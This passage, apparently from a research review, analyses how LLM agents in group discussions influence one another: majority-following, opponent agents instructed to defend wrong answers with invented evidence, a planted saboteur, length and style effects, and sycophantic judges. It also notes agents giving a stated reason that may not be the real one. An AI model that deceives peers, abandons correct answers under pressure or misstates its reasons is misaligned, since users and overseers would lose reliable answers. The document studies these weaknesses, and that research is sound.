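Finally, a weight that fits well doesn't establish a cause. In the invented discussion among A, B, C and D, suppose each agent is certain of its answer in every round. All four end on P and only C started there, so C's influence weight is 1 and everyone else's is 0. The weights would be the same if A had reached P by itself and then persuaded B and D. A better test is to change C's initial belief and see whether the group's final belief moves as the fitted weight predicts. With a weight of 0.3, for example, raising C's initial probability for P from 0.2 to 0.6 should raise the group's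 final probability by 0.12. Even this prediction assumes that the weights stay the same. Bause and colleagues' results suggest that they may not, because more confident agents tend to gain influence.

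## What sways agents apart from the argument

A fitted influence weight measures how much one agent follows another, but not why. An agent that reads its peers' messages sees their reasons, but also how many peers agree, how much each one wrote and what tone it took. To test whether these other features matter, researchers vary one at a time and keep the question and its correct answer the same.

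Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran a wide range of these tests in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. In each trial, one deciding agent reads the answers and short justifications of five peers, in random order, and then answers the question. Some peers are opponents, instructed to argue for one particular wrong answer and allowed to invent evidence. The others are honest and try to answer correctly.

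The questions came from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, BBQ and MetaTool. MetaTool asks whether a request calls for an external tool and which tool fits. Each BBQ question has a clear version, where a short passage contains the answer, and an ambiguous version, where it doesn't and the correct answer is "unknown". The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much less capable than today's, so current models may react differently.

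### The number of opponents

In the first test, all six agents ran the same model. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy, in per cent, with zero, two, three and five opponents among its peers:

| Model | BBQ gender, ambiguous | BBQ gender, clear | MMLU-Pro, STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100, 91, 78, 30 | 82, 74, 65, 45 | 37, 33, 26, 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99, 99, 94, 7 | 83, 65, 40, 20 | 43, 41, 27, 8 |
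| Gemma 3 12B | 96, 95, 81, 0 | 95, 91, 66, 4 | 38, 34, 20, 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95, 89, 61, 1 | 98, 95, 79, 38 | 40, 37, 30, 12 |
| GPT-4o | 97, 96, 83, 17 | 93, 91, 66, 39 | 54, 48, 41, 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98, 93, 68, 42 | 87, 84, 70, 42 | 59, 54, 36, 15 |

Most models lost little accuracy with two opponents and much more with three, when the opponents became the majority. Qwen2.5 14B was an exception on the clear questions, where its accuracy fell 18 points with two opponents. Its drop in accuracy on MetaTool also depended on the task. Its accuracy in judging whether a request needed a tool at all was 56% with one opponent, 41% with two and 9% with three. Its accuracy in choosing which tool to use fell only from 69% with one opponent to 59% with three.

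Adding opponents also lowered the accuracy of o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. When it faced GPT-4o opponents on BBQ's questions about race, its accuracy on the ambiguous version fell from 99% with no opponents to 67% with three and 28% with five. On the clear version, it fell from 99% to 88% and then 72%.

These figures reflect more than the number of opponents. Each opponent replaced an honest peer, so the deciding agent lost correct support as it met more opposition. Five honest peers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the STEM questions from 47% to 54%, although they made little difference in most other cases. The prompt also told the deciding agent to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and showed it no earlier answer of its own, so an agent that followed the majority was partly following instructions. The senior agents in Xie and colleagues'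 conference simulation followed majorities much less when told to judge independently, so a different prompt might reduce these losses too.

### Majorities without arguments

The number of agents who hold a view can also sway others when nobody gives a reason. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave groups of agents a choice between two meaningless options. Each agent starts with a random option. At every step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of the others' current choices and chooses again. The prompt doesn't ask for agreement and, as ScienceAlert notes, the agents remember nothing from earlier rounds. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

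Let m be the first option's lead, which is the number of agents that favour it minus the number that favour the other, divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents favour it, m is 0.2. The probability that an agent then chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. With a lead of 0.2, an agent picks the more popular option 50% of the time if β is 0, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3.

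This formula gives two thresholds for β. When the lead m is small, P(m) is about ½(1 + βm), so agents that choose again produce an average lead of βm. A lead therefore tends to shrink if β is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Full agreement requires a larger β. In a nearly unanimous group of N agents, each agent strays from the majority with a probability of about e^(−2β), so fewer than one is expected to stray at any time only if β exceeds about (ln N)/2, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

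For most models, β fell as groups grew, so each model had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't fit the formula and leaned slightly against small majorities. The researchers found no major differences between models on simple counting tasks, so miscounting alone doesn't explain the weaker models' results.

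The more capable models therefore followed the majority more strongly, at least when they had no reason to prefer either option. An agent that knows the answer has a reason to resist the majority, but Ko and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge often isn't enough. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that two follow-up preprints also found signs of conformity to wrong answers.

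### Length and style

To test length, Ko and colleagues used a single opponent and varied its justification from one sentence to three paragraphs. The deciding agent and its peers all ran Qwen2.5, in either the 7B or the 14B size. The table gives accuracy at the two extremes:

| Task | 7B, one sentence | 7B, three paragraphs | 14B, one sentence | 14B, three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ gender, ambiguous | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
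| BBQ gender, clear | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| BBQ race, ambiguous | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| BBQ race, clear | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, STEM | 35.5% | 33.5% | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, social science | 55.5% | 54.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, humanities | 38.0% | 35.3% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| MetaTool, whether to use a tool | 57.8% | 56.9% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| MetaTool, which tool | 73.8% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

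Length lowered the larger model's score by about ten points on clear questions and by almost nothing on ambiguous ones. It lowered the smaller model's score by three or four points on both. Outside BBQ, the changes are too small to support much of a conclusion. With only 200 social science questions, for example, a one-point drop means two more wrong answers.

The larger model's accuracy losses on clear questions were more closely related to the length of the opponent's justifications than to their format. On the gender questions, the opponent's one-paragraph justifications had 111 words and its five-sentence ones had 117, and accuracy was about 77% with either. Its three-paragraph justifications had 254 words. Some of the effect may still come from the extra argument in longer justifications, and padding short ones with irrelevant sentences would test this.

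In the style test, one opponent claimed expertise, one presented formal logic and evidence, and one appealed to emotion. Against Qwen2.5 7B, none of these styles was more effective than the neutral version, and on some BBQ questions they were slightly less effective. Against Qwen2.5 14B, claims of expertise and appeals to logic reduced accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject group. All three styles reduced accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to seven points, but none did on clear questions.

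For the larger model, style mattered on ambiguous questions and length on clear ones. Ko and colleagues take this as a sign that vulnerability depends on context, but the number of opponents could be a simpler explanation. The length test had one opponent, which the 14B model almost always resisted on ambiguous questions. The style test had three, and the model's accuracy on the clear gender questions was already down to 40% before style was varied, so there may have been few easily overturned answers left for style to affect. Running both tests with the same number of opponents would settle this. The neutral opponents were also allowed to claim false authority, so the comparison may understate the effect of such claims.

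### The size of the peer's model

Ko and colleagues also changed the opponents' model while keeping the deciding agent the same:

| Deciding agent | Opponents' model | BBQ, one opponent | BBQ, three | MMLU-Pro, one opponent | MMLU-Pro, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 88.9% | 75.0% | 38.8% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | 87.2% | 69.7% | 37.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | 84.4% | 67.0% | 37.6% | 25.2% |
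| Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 7B | 93.0% | 78.9% | 46.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 14B | 92.3% | 69.4% | 46.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o | 91.5% | 72.4% | 46.5% | 35.1% |

Within the Qwen and Gemma 3 families, larger opponents lowered an agent's accuracy more. Three 12B Gemma 3 opponents lowered a 12B agent's accuracy on BBQ to 76%, while three 4B opponents left it at 93%. But three GPT-4o opponents, though more capable, hurt Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy less than three copies of itself did. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find arguments from their own model family more persuasive. Opponent size also made almost no difference on ambiguous BBQ questions. Qwen2.5 7B scored 78% on the ambiguous gender questions against either three 7B or three 14B opponents. On the clear version, it scored 65% against the 7B opponents and 54% against the 14B ones.

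The researchers describe this as an effect of perceived expertise, but the deciding agent never learns which model wrote a message. A model's size can therefore affect the decision only through the text, for instance if larger models write better arguments for a falsehood. The 14B model also wrote longer one-sentence justifications on the clear gender questions, averaging 53 words to the 7B model's 38. Length alone probably doesn't explain the effect, because a 7B opponent that wrote 53 words did no more damage to a 7B deciding agent than one that wrote 38.

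Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found no reliable advantage for larger models. They studied pairs of agents, a listener (which they call the "judge") and a peer. Each agent classified a text ten times and explained its answers. The listener then saw one of its own answers and an opposing answer from the peer, both with explanations, and decided again. The tasks were to tell positive from negative statements, answer yes-or-no questions that call for common sense, and detect sarcasm, with 238,682 items in total.

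The influence score is the rise in the probability that the listener gives the peer's answer. If a listener calls a remark sarcastic 10% of the time when alone and 80% of the time after reading a peer's response that calls it sarcastic, the score for that item is 0.7. If a listener wavers when alone, the researchers can test it with a peer on each side and add the two shifts. A listener that says "sarcastic" 60% of the time can shift by at most 0.4 towards that answer and 0.6 towards the other, so the maximum score is still 1. The researchers record shifts away from the peer's answer separately, as backfiring.

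Most scores were above 0.5, so a single dissenting peer often changed the listener's answer. Scores varied more by listener than by peer. Across the four largest models and three tasks, the standard deviation of average scores was 0.19 when grouped by listener and 0.10 when grouped by peer. Gemma 3 27B was the easiest to sway on every task, with averages of 0.78 to 0.89, but was also among the more persuasive peers. GPT-OSS 20B was persuasive and hard to sway, especially on sarcasm, where its average as a listener was 0.28. Persuading others and resisting persuasion are therefore separate properties, and a single "influence" rating per model would not distinguish them.

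The size comparison covers only the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Larger models were more persuasive on average, but mainly because of pairs in which both agents ran the same model. When a small model was paired with a large one, small Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as the large ones, but small Qwen models rarely persuaded large ones. Small peers also caused more backfiring, perhaps because the listener treated their weaker explanations as further support for its own view.

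Same-model pairs are hard to compare with mixed pairs because two copies of a model can disagree only on items it answers inconsistently, while two different models can also disagree on items that each answers consistently. The final scores give equal weight to every combination of consistent and inconsistent models, however rare, so they don't estimate how often answers would change in ordinary use.

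### Certainty and the listener's own answer

Laustsen and colleagues found that models tended to be easier to sway when they were more certain, measured as the share of items a model labelled the same way in all ten attempts. The rank correlation was 0.61, but it rests on only twelve combinations of model and task, with each model appearing three times. This is weak evidence that certainty makes models more persuadable, though better evidence that it doesn't protect them from being swayed.

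One reason may be that a model can be consistent without knowing the answer. Gemma 3 27B chose between two sarcasm labels, and it gave one of them to 92% of items on every attempt. Neither label was correct for more than about 54% of items, so the model was consistently wrong on more than a third of them. A model that favors one label for little reason might well switch as soon as a peer offers an argument for the other.

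This is compatible with Bause and colleagues' finding that confident agents gained influence. They compared copies of one model by the probabilities each reported, whereas Laustsen and colleagues compared different models by how consistently they answered. Confidence could predict which of several copies will prevail on a question but be a poor predictor of which of two models is harder to persuade.

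How easily a model is swayed also depends on what it sees. On the sarcasm task, Laustsen and colleagues removed either the listener's own earlier answer or both agents' explanations:

| Listener | Peer | Full version | No earlier answer | No explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Qwen seemed hard to sway in the full version, but only when it could read its earlier answer and the reasons for it. Llama hardly changed. Ko and colleagues' deciding agents had no earlier answer to read, so some of them may have been easier to sway than they would be in an ordinary debate.

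A further test swapped the two agents' answers and explanations, so that each agent saw its peer's as its own and its own as its peer's. Llama became harder to sway (its score with GPT-OSS as the peer fell from 0.58 to 0.43), and GPT-OSS became easier to sway (its score rose from 0.11 to 0.39). Both models favoured GPT-OSS's explanations whichever agent they appeared to come from. This may be because GPT-OSS's arguments were better or just because they were longer, averaging 23 words to Llama's seven.

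### Do larger models lead?

The large models in Minegishi and colleagues' naming game usually imposed their label on the population, and larger opponents did more damage in Ko and colleagues' study. Laustsen and colleagues found no such pattern. Whether the task has a correct answer can't by itself explain the difference, because Ko's and Laustsen's studies both used tasks with answer keys, while the naming game has no correct answer.

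The difference between pairs and groups is more promising. Even in Ko and colleagues' data, size mattered little when there was only one opponent. Replacing one 7B opponent with a 14B one lowered the 14B deciding agent's score by 0.7 points on BBQ and 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. Replacing three 7B opponents with 14B ones lowered it by 9.5 and 6.1 points. An advantage too small to notice in a single message may become visible when several peers have it. However, a lone opponent among four honest peers isn't the same as a pair, because the honest peers can contradict it.

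The number of exchanges may matter in a similar way. In the naming game, a small advantage in consistency can build up over many interactions, but Laustsen and colleagues' listeners reconsidered only once. No experiment described here varies the number of exchanges while keeping the models and task fixed, so this explanation is untested.

The peers' instructions also differed. Ko and colleagues told opponents to defend a falsehood as persuasively as possible, while the peers in Laustsen and colleagues' study explained answers they had actually chosen. Arguing persuasively for a falsehood probably gives a capable model more room to use its skill than briefly explaining why a remark sounds sarcastic.

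*Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that smaller models deferred to larger ones most of the time in conversations over several turns. When the researchers rotated the answers, larger models deferred to smaller ones more often than before, so the model's identity may not be the only cause. Groups of identical models showed no consistent hierarchy, and system prompts could change which models deferred. Model size may therefore influence a discussion without determining its outcome.

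### When following others is reasonable

An agent can have good reason to change its answer to match a majority or a capable peer, so not every such change should count as an error. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on two-option questions, a peer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the peer is right in 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%, of cases, so an agent that can't check the answer should follow the peer.

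Agreement among several peers can be stronger evidence still. On a ten-option question, suppose each agent is right 40% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other nine options. If an agent chooses Y and three independent peers all choose X, then X is correct with probability 0.94, because honest agents would rarely choose the same wrong option. So an agent that follows three opponents on MMLU-Pro isn't necessarily weighing the evidence badly. It doesn't know that the researchers told all three to give the same wrong answer. Its loss of accuracy measures how easily coordinated deception can exploit the rule of following the majority, which works among honest peers.

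That defence is much weaker for clear BBQ questions, since the deciding agent can find the answer in the passage. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, a fight began when a bartender refused to serve a man, who threw a bottle at the bartender's head. Three of the five peers claimed that nobody could tell who started it. The deciding agent agreed and, when asked for its reasoning, cited "the majority of the responses". That may not be the real reason for its choice, but the agent should have given the passage more weight than the number of peers who agreed.

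The calculation also depends on the peers choosing independently, which copies of one model usually don't do. If the three peers always make the same choice, X and Y are each 30% likely to be correct.

There is some evidence that deference helps. Laustsen and colleagues found that small models improved more after hearing from large peers than large models did after hearing from small ones. Exchanges between different models also gave better results than exchanges between copies of the same model. The benefit depended on the task. Accuracy, measured by a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, rose most on sarcasm, the hardest task. It generally fell on telling positive from negative statements, where the listening models needed less help.

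People also treat advice as evidence. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, participants were more likely to choose an option, and more confident in it, when their advisers' choices gave more evidence for it. How they combined the advisers' accuracy with the majority's view did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers.

Following a confident peer is reasonable only when that confidence is well calibrated, and Gemma's consistency on sarcasm was a poor indicator of its accuracy. A track record is better evidence than a confident tone, and Batra and colleagues found that labels describing a peer's record swayed agents more than a professor's title did. But an agent has to trust that such a label is accurate. A language model can produce long messages and claims of expertise with almost no effort, and one operator can run three opponents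 nearly as easily as one.

To test whether agents defer sensibly, a researcher could vary how often peers are right and how much their errors overlap. The researcher would give the deciding agent an accurate record of both, then compare how often it follows its peers with how often it should. An agent that weighs the evidence well would often follow reliable, independent peers and disregard extra copies of the same peer.

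## Whether the best reasoning carries the group

Deferring to peers helps an agent only if the peers it follows tend to reason well. To check this, researchers need to grade each agent's reasoning without considering whether it persuaded anyone, then compare that grade with the agent's influence.

### Grading reasoning apart from its effect

The strictest method is to check each step of an argument against a known solution. Logic puzzles suit this well. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which each character is a knight (always truthful), a knave (always lying) or a spy (free to do either). One puzzle has four characters, exactly one of whom is a spy:

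- Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role.
- Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth.
- Olivia says that exactly one of Violet and Rachel is telling the truth.
- Peter says that exactly one of two claims is true: that the number of knaves is even, and that an odd number of the other three are lying.

Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter is the spy. Suppose an agent works out that Rachel and Violet are knights and that Olivia lied, but then calls Olivia the spy. That would make Peter a knight or a knave. If he is a knight, both of his claims are true, which makes his statement false. If he is a knave, only the second claim is true, which makes his statement true. Both cases are impossible because knights tell the truth and knaves lie, so a checker can credit the agent's first three conclusions and locate the mistake in the fourth.

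Few questions have such clear steps. A reference solution may also leave out a valid way of reaching the answer, so the checker has to accept equivalent steps.

For questions about policy or values, experts can rate each argument without knowing which agent wrote it, how the other agents responded or which answer won. At least two experts should rate each argument, so that researchers can report how often the raters agree. Removing the final answer makes it harder for raters to reward conclusions they already favour, although they can usually infer it from the argument.

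Expert rating is slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model grade the arguments. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of each argument from 1 to 4 and counted ratings of 3 or 4 as high quality.

Such graders have biases of their own. Wu and colleagues mention that language models judging debates tend to prefer longer arguments and arguments in a particular position, and to agree too readily (sycophancy). A grader may also score reasoning too highly because the writing is polished. It might favour text from its own model family too, just as Ko and colleagues suggested that debating agents find such text more persuasive.

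These biases are especially harmful here because the debating agents may share them. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.6 with influence and 0.5 with the grade, and nothing else links influence to the grade. Influence and the grade will then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, even if sound reasoning has no effect on either. A researcher might conclude that better reasoners have more influence, when the grader and the agents are only responding to length. The comparison is circular because the grade includes some of the persuasiveness it was supposed to exclude.

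A grader's instructions can create a similar problem. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini score how much each agent echoed its peers instead of reasoning independently. Agents with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often (correlation 0.90). Yao and colleagues infer that superficial agreement led these agents to give in. But they had instructed the grader to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so abandoning a correct answer could have raised the score.

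Researchers can test a grader by giving it pairs of arguments that differ in one respect. Rewriting a sound argument more plainly or briefly should leave its grade about the same, while adding a false step to a polished argument should lower its grade. The grader should come from a model family that took no part in the discussion, and it shouldn't see later messages, which would reveal who won.

### Two tests

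The first test is the rank correlation between influence and reasoning quality. Researchers rank the agents on both and calculate Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents.

In the invented discussion, D has the best reasoning score, followed by B, A and C. The order by token share is A, B, C, D. The differences in rank are 2 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 3 for D, and their squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.40. The other two measures have ties, so each tied agent gets the average of the tied ranks, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the ranks.

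| | A | B | C | D | Correlation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score, rank | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | |
| Token share, rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −0.40 |
| Reply share, rank | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | −0.21 |
| Adoption credit, rank | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 | −0.95 |

All three correlations are negative, but their sizes differ greatly, so a report of this test has to state which measure of influence it used. One discussion is also too little evidence. If the four reasoning scores were randomly assigned to the agents, C and A would get the two lowest, in that order, one time in twelve, and that ordering is enough to produce the −0.95. Researchers should therefore average ρ over many discussions.

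The second test compares how often agents adopt a peer's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. It needs an answer key but no grader. An agent has an opportunity to adopt an answer each time it reads one that differs from its own. In round 2 of the example, each of the four agents reads three other answers, giving 12 opportunities. In round 3, A and C both hold P, so each agent reads only two other answers, giving eight. The right answer, Q, accounts for six of these 20 opportunities, and nobody adopts it. Wrong answers account for the other 14, and agents adopt them three times, or 21% of the time. A group that recognises good answers would adopt right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

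Right answers often have more supporters, and agents tend to follow majorities, so a fair comparison of adoption rates uses right and wrong answers with equal support. Researchers should also subtract the rate at which agents reach the same answers in a reflection control. Because a right answer can rest on bad reasoning, researchers who have grades for the arguments can instead compare the adoption rates of well-reasoned and badly reasoned answers.

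Wu and colleagues called an agent's behaviour rational if the agent followed a highly graded argument, whether its own or a peer's. Agents that behaved rationally ended with the right role for a character more than 90% of the time. For all but one model, agents that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. Part of this difference may come from the grader, because a grading model that can solve the puzzle may give high marks to any argument with the right conclusion.

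In puzzles with eight characters, teammates ended up right 80% of the time after a highly graded argument from gpt-5-mini, but 93% of the time after one from the weaker gpt-4.1-mini. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker agents can't judge the quality of the arguments they read. But the two models debated in different teams, and gpt-4.1-mini's teammates included the strong gemini-2.5-flash, so the difference may come partly from the teammates.

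### Why discussion may not favour the right answer

In the tally model by Choi and colleagues, discussion leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged. This result requires that each agent count every answer equally, and that the average belief in the right answer among the agents it hears, including itself, equal its own.

This condition holds if all agents start with the same belief and hear everyone. It fails for an expert among novices. If the expert gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and three novices give it 0.3, the group average is 0.45, so discussion tends to lower the expert's belief and raise the novices'. For mixed groups, Choi and colleagues define a group-level quantity whose expected value stays the same.

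Discussion can make a group's vote less accurate even when the average belief stays the same. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion makes them all agree and each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 60% of the time too.

Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the accuracy of a vote without discussion. With N agents, K options and a margin Δ between the probability of the right answer and that of the next most likely one, the vote is right with probability at least

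1 − exp[−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²]

provided that N exceeds K/Δ². For four options and a margin of 0.2, this guarantee requires more than 100 agents and reaches 99% at about 1,000. Actual accuracy can be much higher than this bound, and the paper gives a sharper result for small groups. The proof assumes that the right answer is the most likely one. If a wrong answer is more likely, adding voters makes the group more confident in the mistake.

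In their experiments, voting had the largest advantage over discussion in arithmetic. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent was right 81% of the time, and a vote among five was right 99%. When the five discussed their answers, accuracy was 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. On medical questions, where the agents had personas such as doctor and psychologist, discussion did slightly better than voting (about 84% against 82%).

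The researchers then changed the rules so that updates would favour right answers. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-7B and five rounds of discussion in which everyone heard everyone:

| Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 71% |
| Agents in the majority keep their answer | 75% |
| Agents adopt the majority answer 30% of the time | 76% |
| Vote without discussion | 77% |
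| Agents that reach the right answer keep it | 83% |

The last rule requires the answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. It shows that right answers often appear during discussion and then disappear. It also overstates what better discussion could achieve, because it preserves lucky guesses. An agent that switches randomly among four options will eventually pick the right one, and the rule then keeps that answer.

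### How right answers get lost

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) examined such losses in groups of three agents that revised their answers over two rounds. They tested ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all of them weak by current standards. Accuracy after discussion, compared with a vote on the initial answers, changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Combinations that improved | Combinations that got worse | Change in accuracy |
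|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0 | 10 | −8.0 to −0.8 points |
| MMLU | 3 | 7 | −12.0 to +5.6 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6 | 4 | −6.8 to +4.4 points |

Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, since each figure comes from five samples of 100 questions. But accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell in all ten combinations, which is hard to attribute to chance. It fell even in groups with more strong members than weak ones. Two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent did 2.2 points worse on CommonsenseQA after discussion and 2.0 points worse on MMLU.

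Overall, harmful shifts outnumbered corrective ones, so accuracy fell, but this doesn't show that agents find wrong answers more persuasive. Suppose agents start with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, then abandon 10% of the right answers and correct 30% of the wrong ones. The eight harmful shifts outnumber the six corrective ones, and the number of right answers falls to 78, even though a wrong answer was three times as likely to be corrected as a right answer was to be abandoned. Judging whether agents can tell right from wrong therefore requires comparing the rates of the two kinds of shift, not just their counts.

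Harmful shifts were most frequent when no other agent shared the right answer, and became less frequent as more peers shared it. Pressure from the majority is a natural explanation, but an agent that stands alone may also be facing a harder question, on which it would have wavered anyway. Wynn and colleagues had no reflection control to separate these explanations.

To give agents a stronger incentive to be right, the prompt was changed to promise a payoff for each correct answer and instruct them to maximise it. This didn't clearly reduce harmful shifts, and in many cases there were more of them.

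Stronger models are more likely to break from a wrong majority, but they usually don't. When Wu and colleagues' agents started a round in a wrong majority, gemini-2.5-flash ended it with the right answer 34.4% of the time, gpt-5-mini 30.0% and gemini-2.5-flash-lite as little as 3.6%. All models kept the right answer more than 97% of the time when they started in a correct majority.

Agents rarely moved from a wrong majority to the right answer, but in a regression these moves contributed more to the group's final accuracy than any other kind of change. Their contribution grew as the puzzles became harder. The voting rule explains part of this. If two of three agents are wrong, one of them switching to the right answer reverses the result, while an agent that stays in a correct majority changes nothing.

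Yao and colleagues measured how often a group doesn't end up unanimously agreeing on the right answer when its agents disagree at first and at least one is right. They called this disagreement collapse. The agents ran Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B. Without a judge, collapse occurred in 55% to 86% of cases with two agents and 27% to 52% with three.

This measure is stricter than a vote. If two of three agents finish on the right answer, the vote is correct but the case still counts as a collapse. With a judge, a case counts as a collapse only if the judge picks the wrong answer, which partly explains the lower rates in two-agent debates with a judge (36% to 46%). When two agents disagree and one is right, a judge choosing at random would fail 50% of the time, so these judges were only a little better than chance at recognising the right side.

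### What teams do with an expert

If agents lose right answers because they can't tell who is right, naming the best-informed member should help. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Four agents first answered alone, then discussed the question for four rounds and took a majority vote. Each benchmark contributed 100 questions, and each team combined four models of different ability. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

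| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% for teams that knew who the expert was, but those figures come from the teams that didn't know. The shortfall is measured against the score a team would get by always choosing a member with the right answer when there is one. On Humanity's Last Exam, that score is 47.5 and the team scored 28, so the shortfall is (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, or 41.1%. The same calculation for teams that knew the expert gives shortfalls of about 4% to 24%, and these teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

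The last column is a demanding standard because it includes lucky guesses. If four agents guess on a ten-option question, at least one is right 34% of the time, but no discussion could reveal which one. Naming the expert gave teams information they wouldn't have in practice. The researchers chose the expert for each question by checking who had answered correctly, and the instructions for SimpleQA described the expert's answer as known to be correct. This help makes beating the best single model less impressive, and the remaining shortfall means that agents sometimes rejected a right answer after hearing that it was the expert's.

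The evidence that teams hold experts back is stronger in three tasks borrowed from research on human groups. In two of them, teams rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival, after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. In the third, they rank four candidates for student president. The researchers gave one agent the information needed for a good ranking. A team's error is the sum of the distances between each item's position and its correct position, so lower is better:

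| Task | Expert alone | Four experts together | One named expert and three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so the problem was adding three agents without the information, not discussion itself. Telling the teams who the expert was made almost no difference in the two survival tasks and helped somewhat in the third. According to research that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams reliably match their expert once they know who it is. The agent teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so newer models may behave differently.

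Transcripts suggest that the agents compromised. In one discussion of the moon task, a non-expert wanted to move a heating unit up to seventh place. The expert refused, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Gemini 3.0 Pro classified such responses, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94% of its labels. Teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further behind the expert, with correlations of 0.55 in the moon task and 0.69 in the student task. Teams whose non-experts deferred more did better. The pattern in the sea task was similar but not statistically significant.

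These correlations are partly automatic, because changing a nearly correct ranking to reach a compromise usually adds error, but they still show where the loss occurs. The fitted influence weights show routing regret even though the teams knew who deserved the weight. The loss also grew as team size increased from two to four to eight agents. An automatically optimised prompt told agents to copy the expert unless they had a very strong reason not to. This reduced the error in the moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert alone still did better, at 13.6.

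Compromise can help when a member is malicious. In another test, one agent was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team, but performance on the two survival tasks hardly suffered. Pappu and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes both good and bad advice. This is plausible, but they ran only three trials per condition, and nobody introduced the saboteur as an expert. A better test of the trade-off would label the saboteur as the expert and check whether teams that follow real experts also follow a false one.

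### Debates that favour the right answer

Older work gives more reason for optimism about persuasion. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for opposing answers before a judge that couldn't read the text the question was about. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, possibly because the side with the right answer has better evidence, so greater skill helps it more. But those debaters argued for assigned answers, and the judge had no position to defend. In a deliberation, the same agents make and hear the arguments, and they can give up a right answer.

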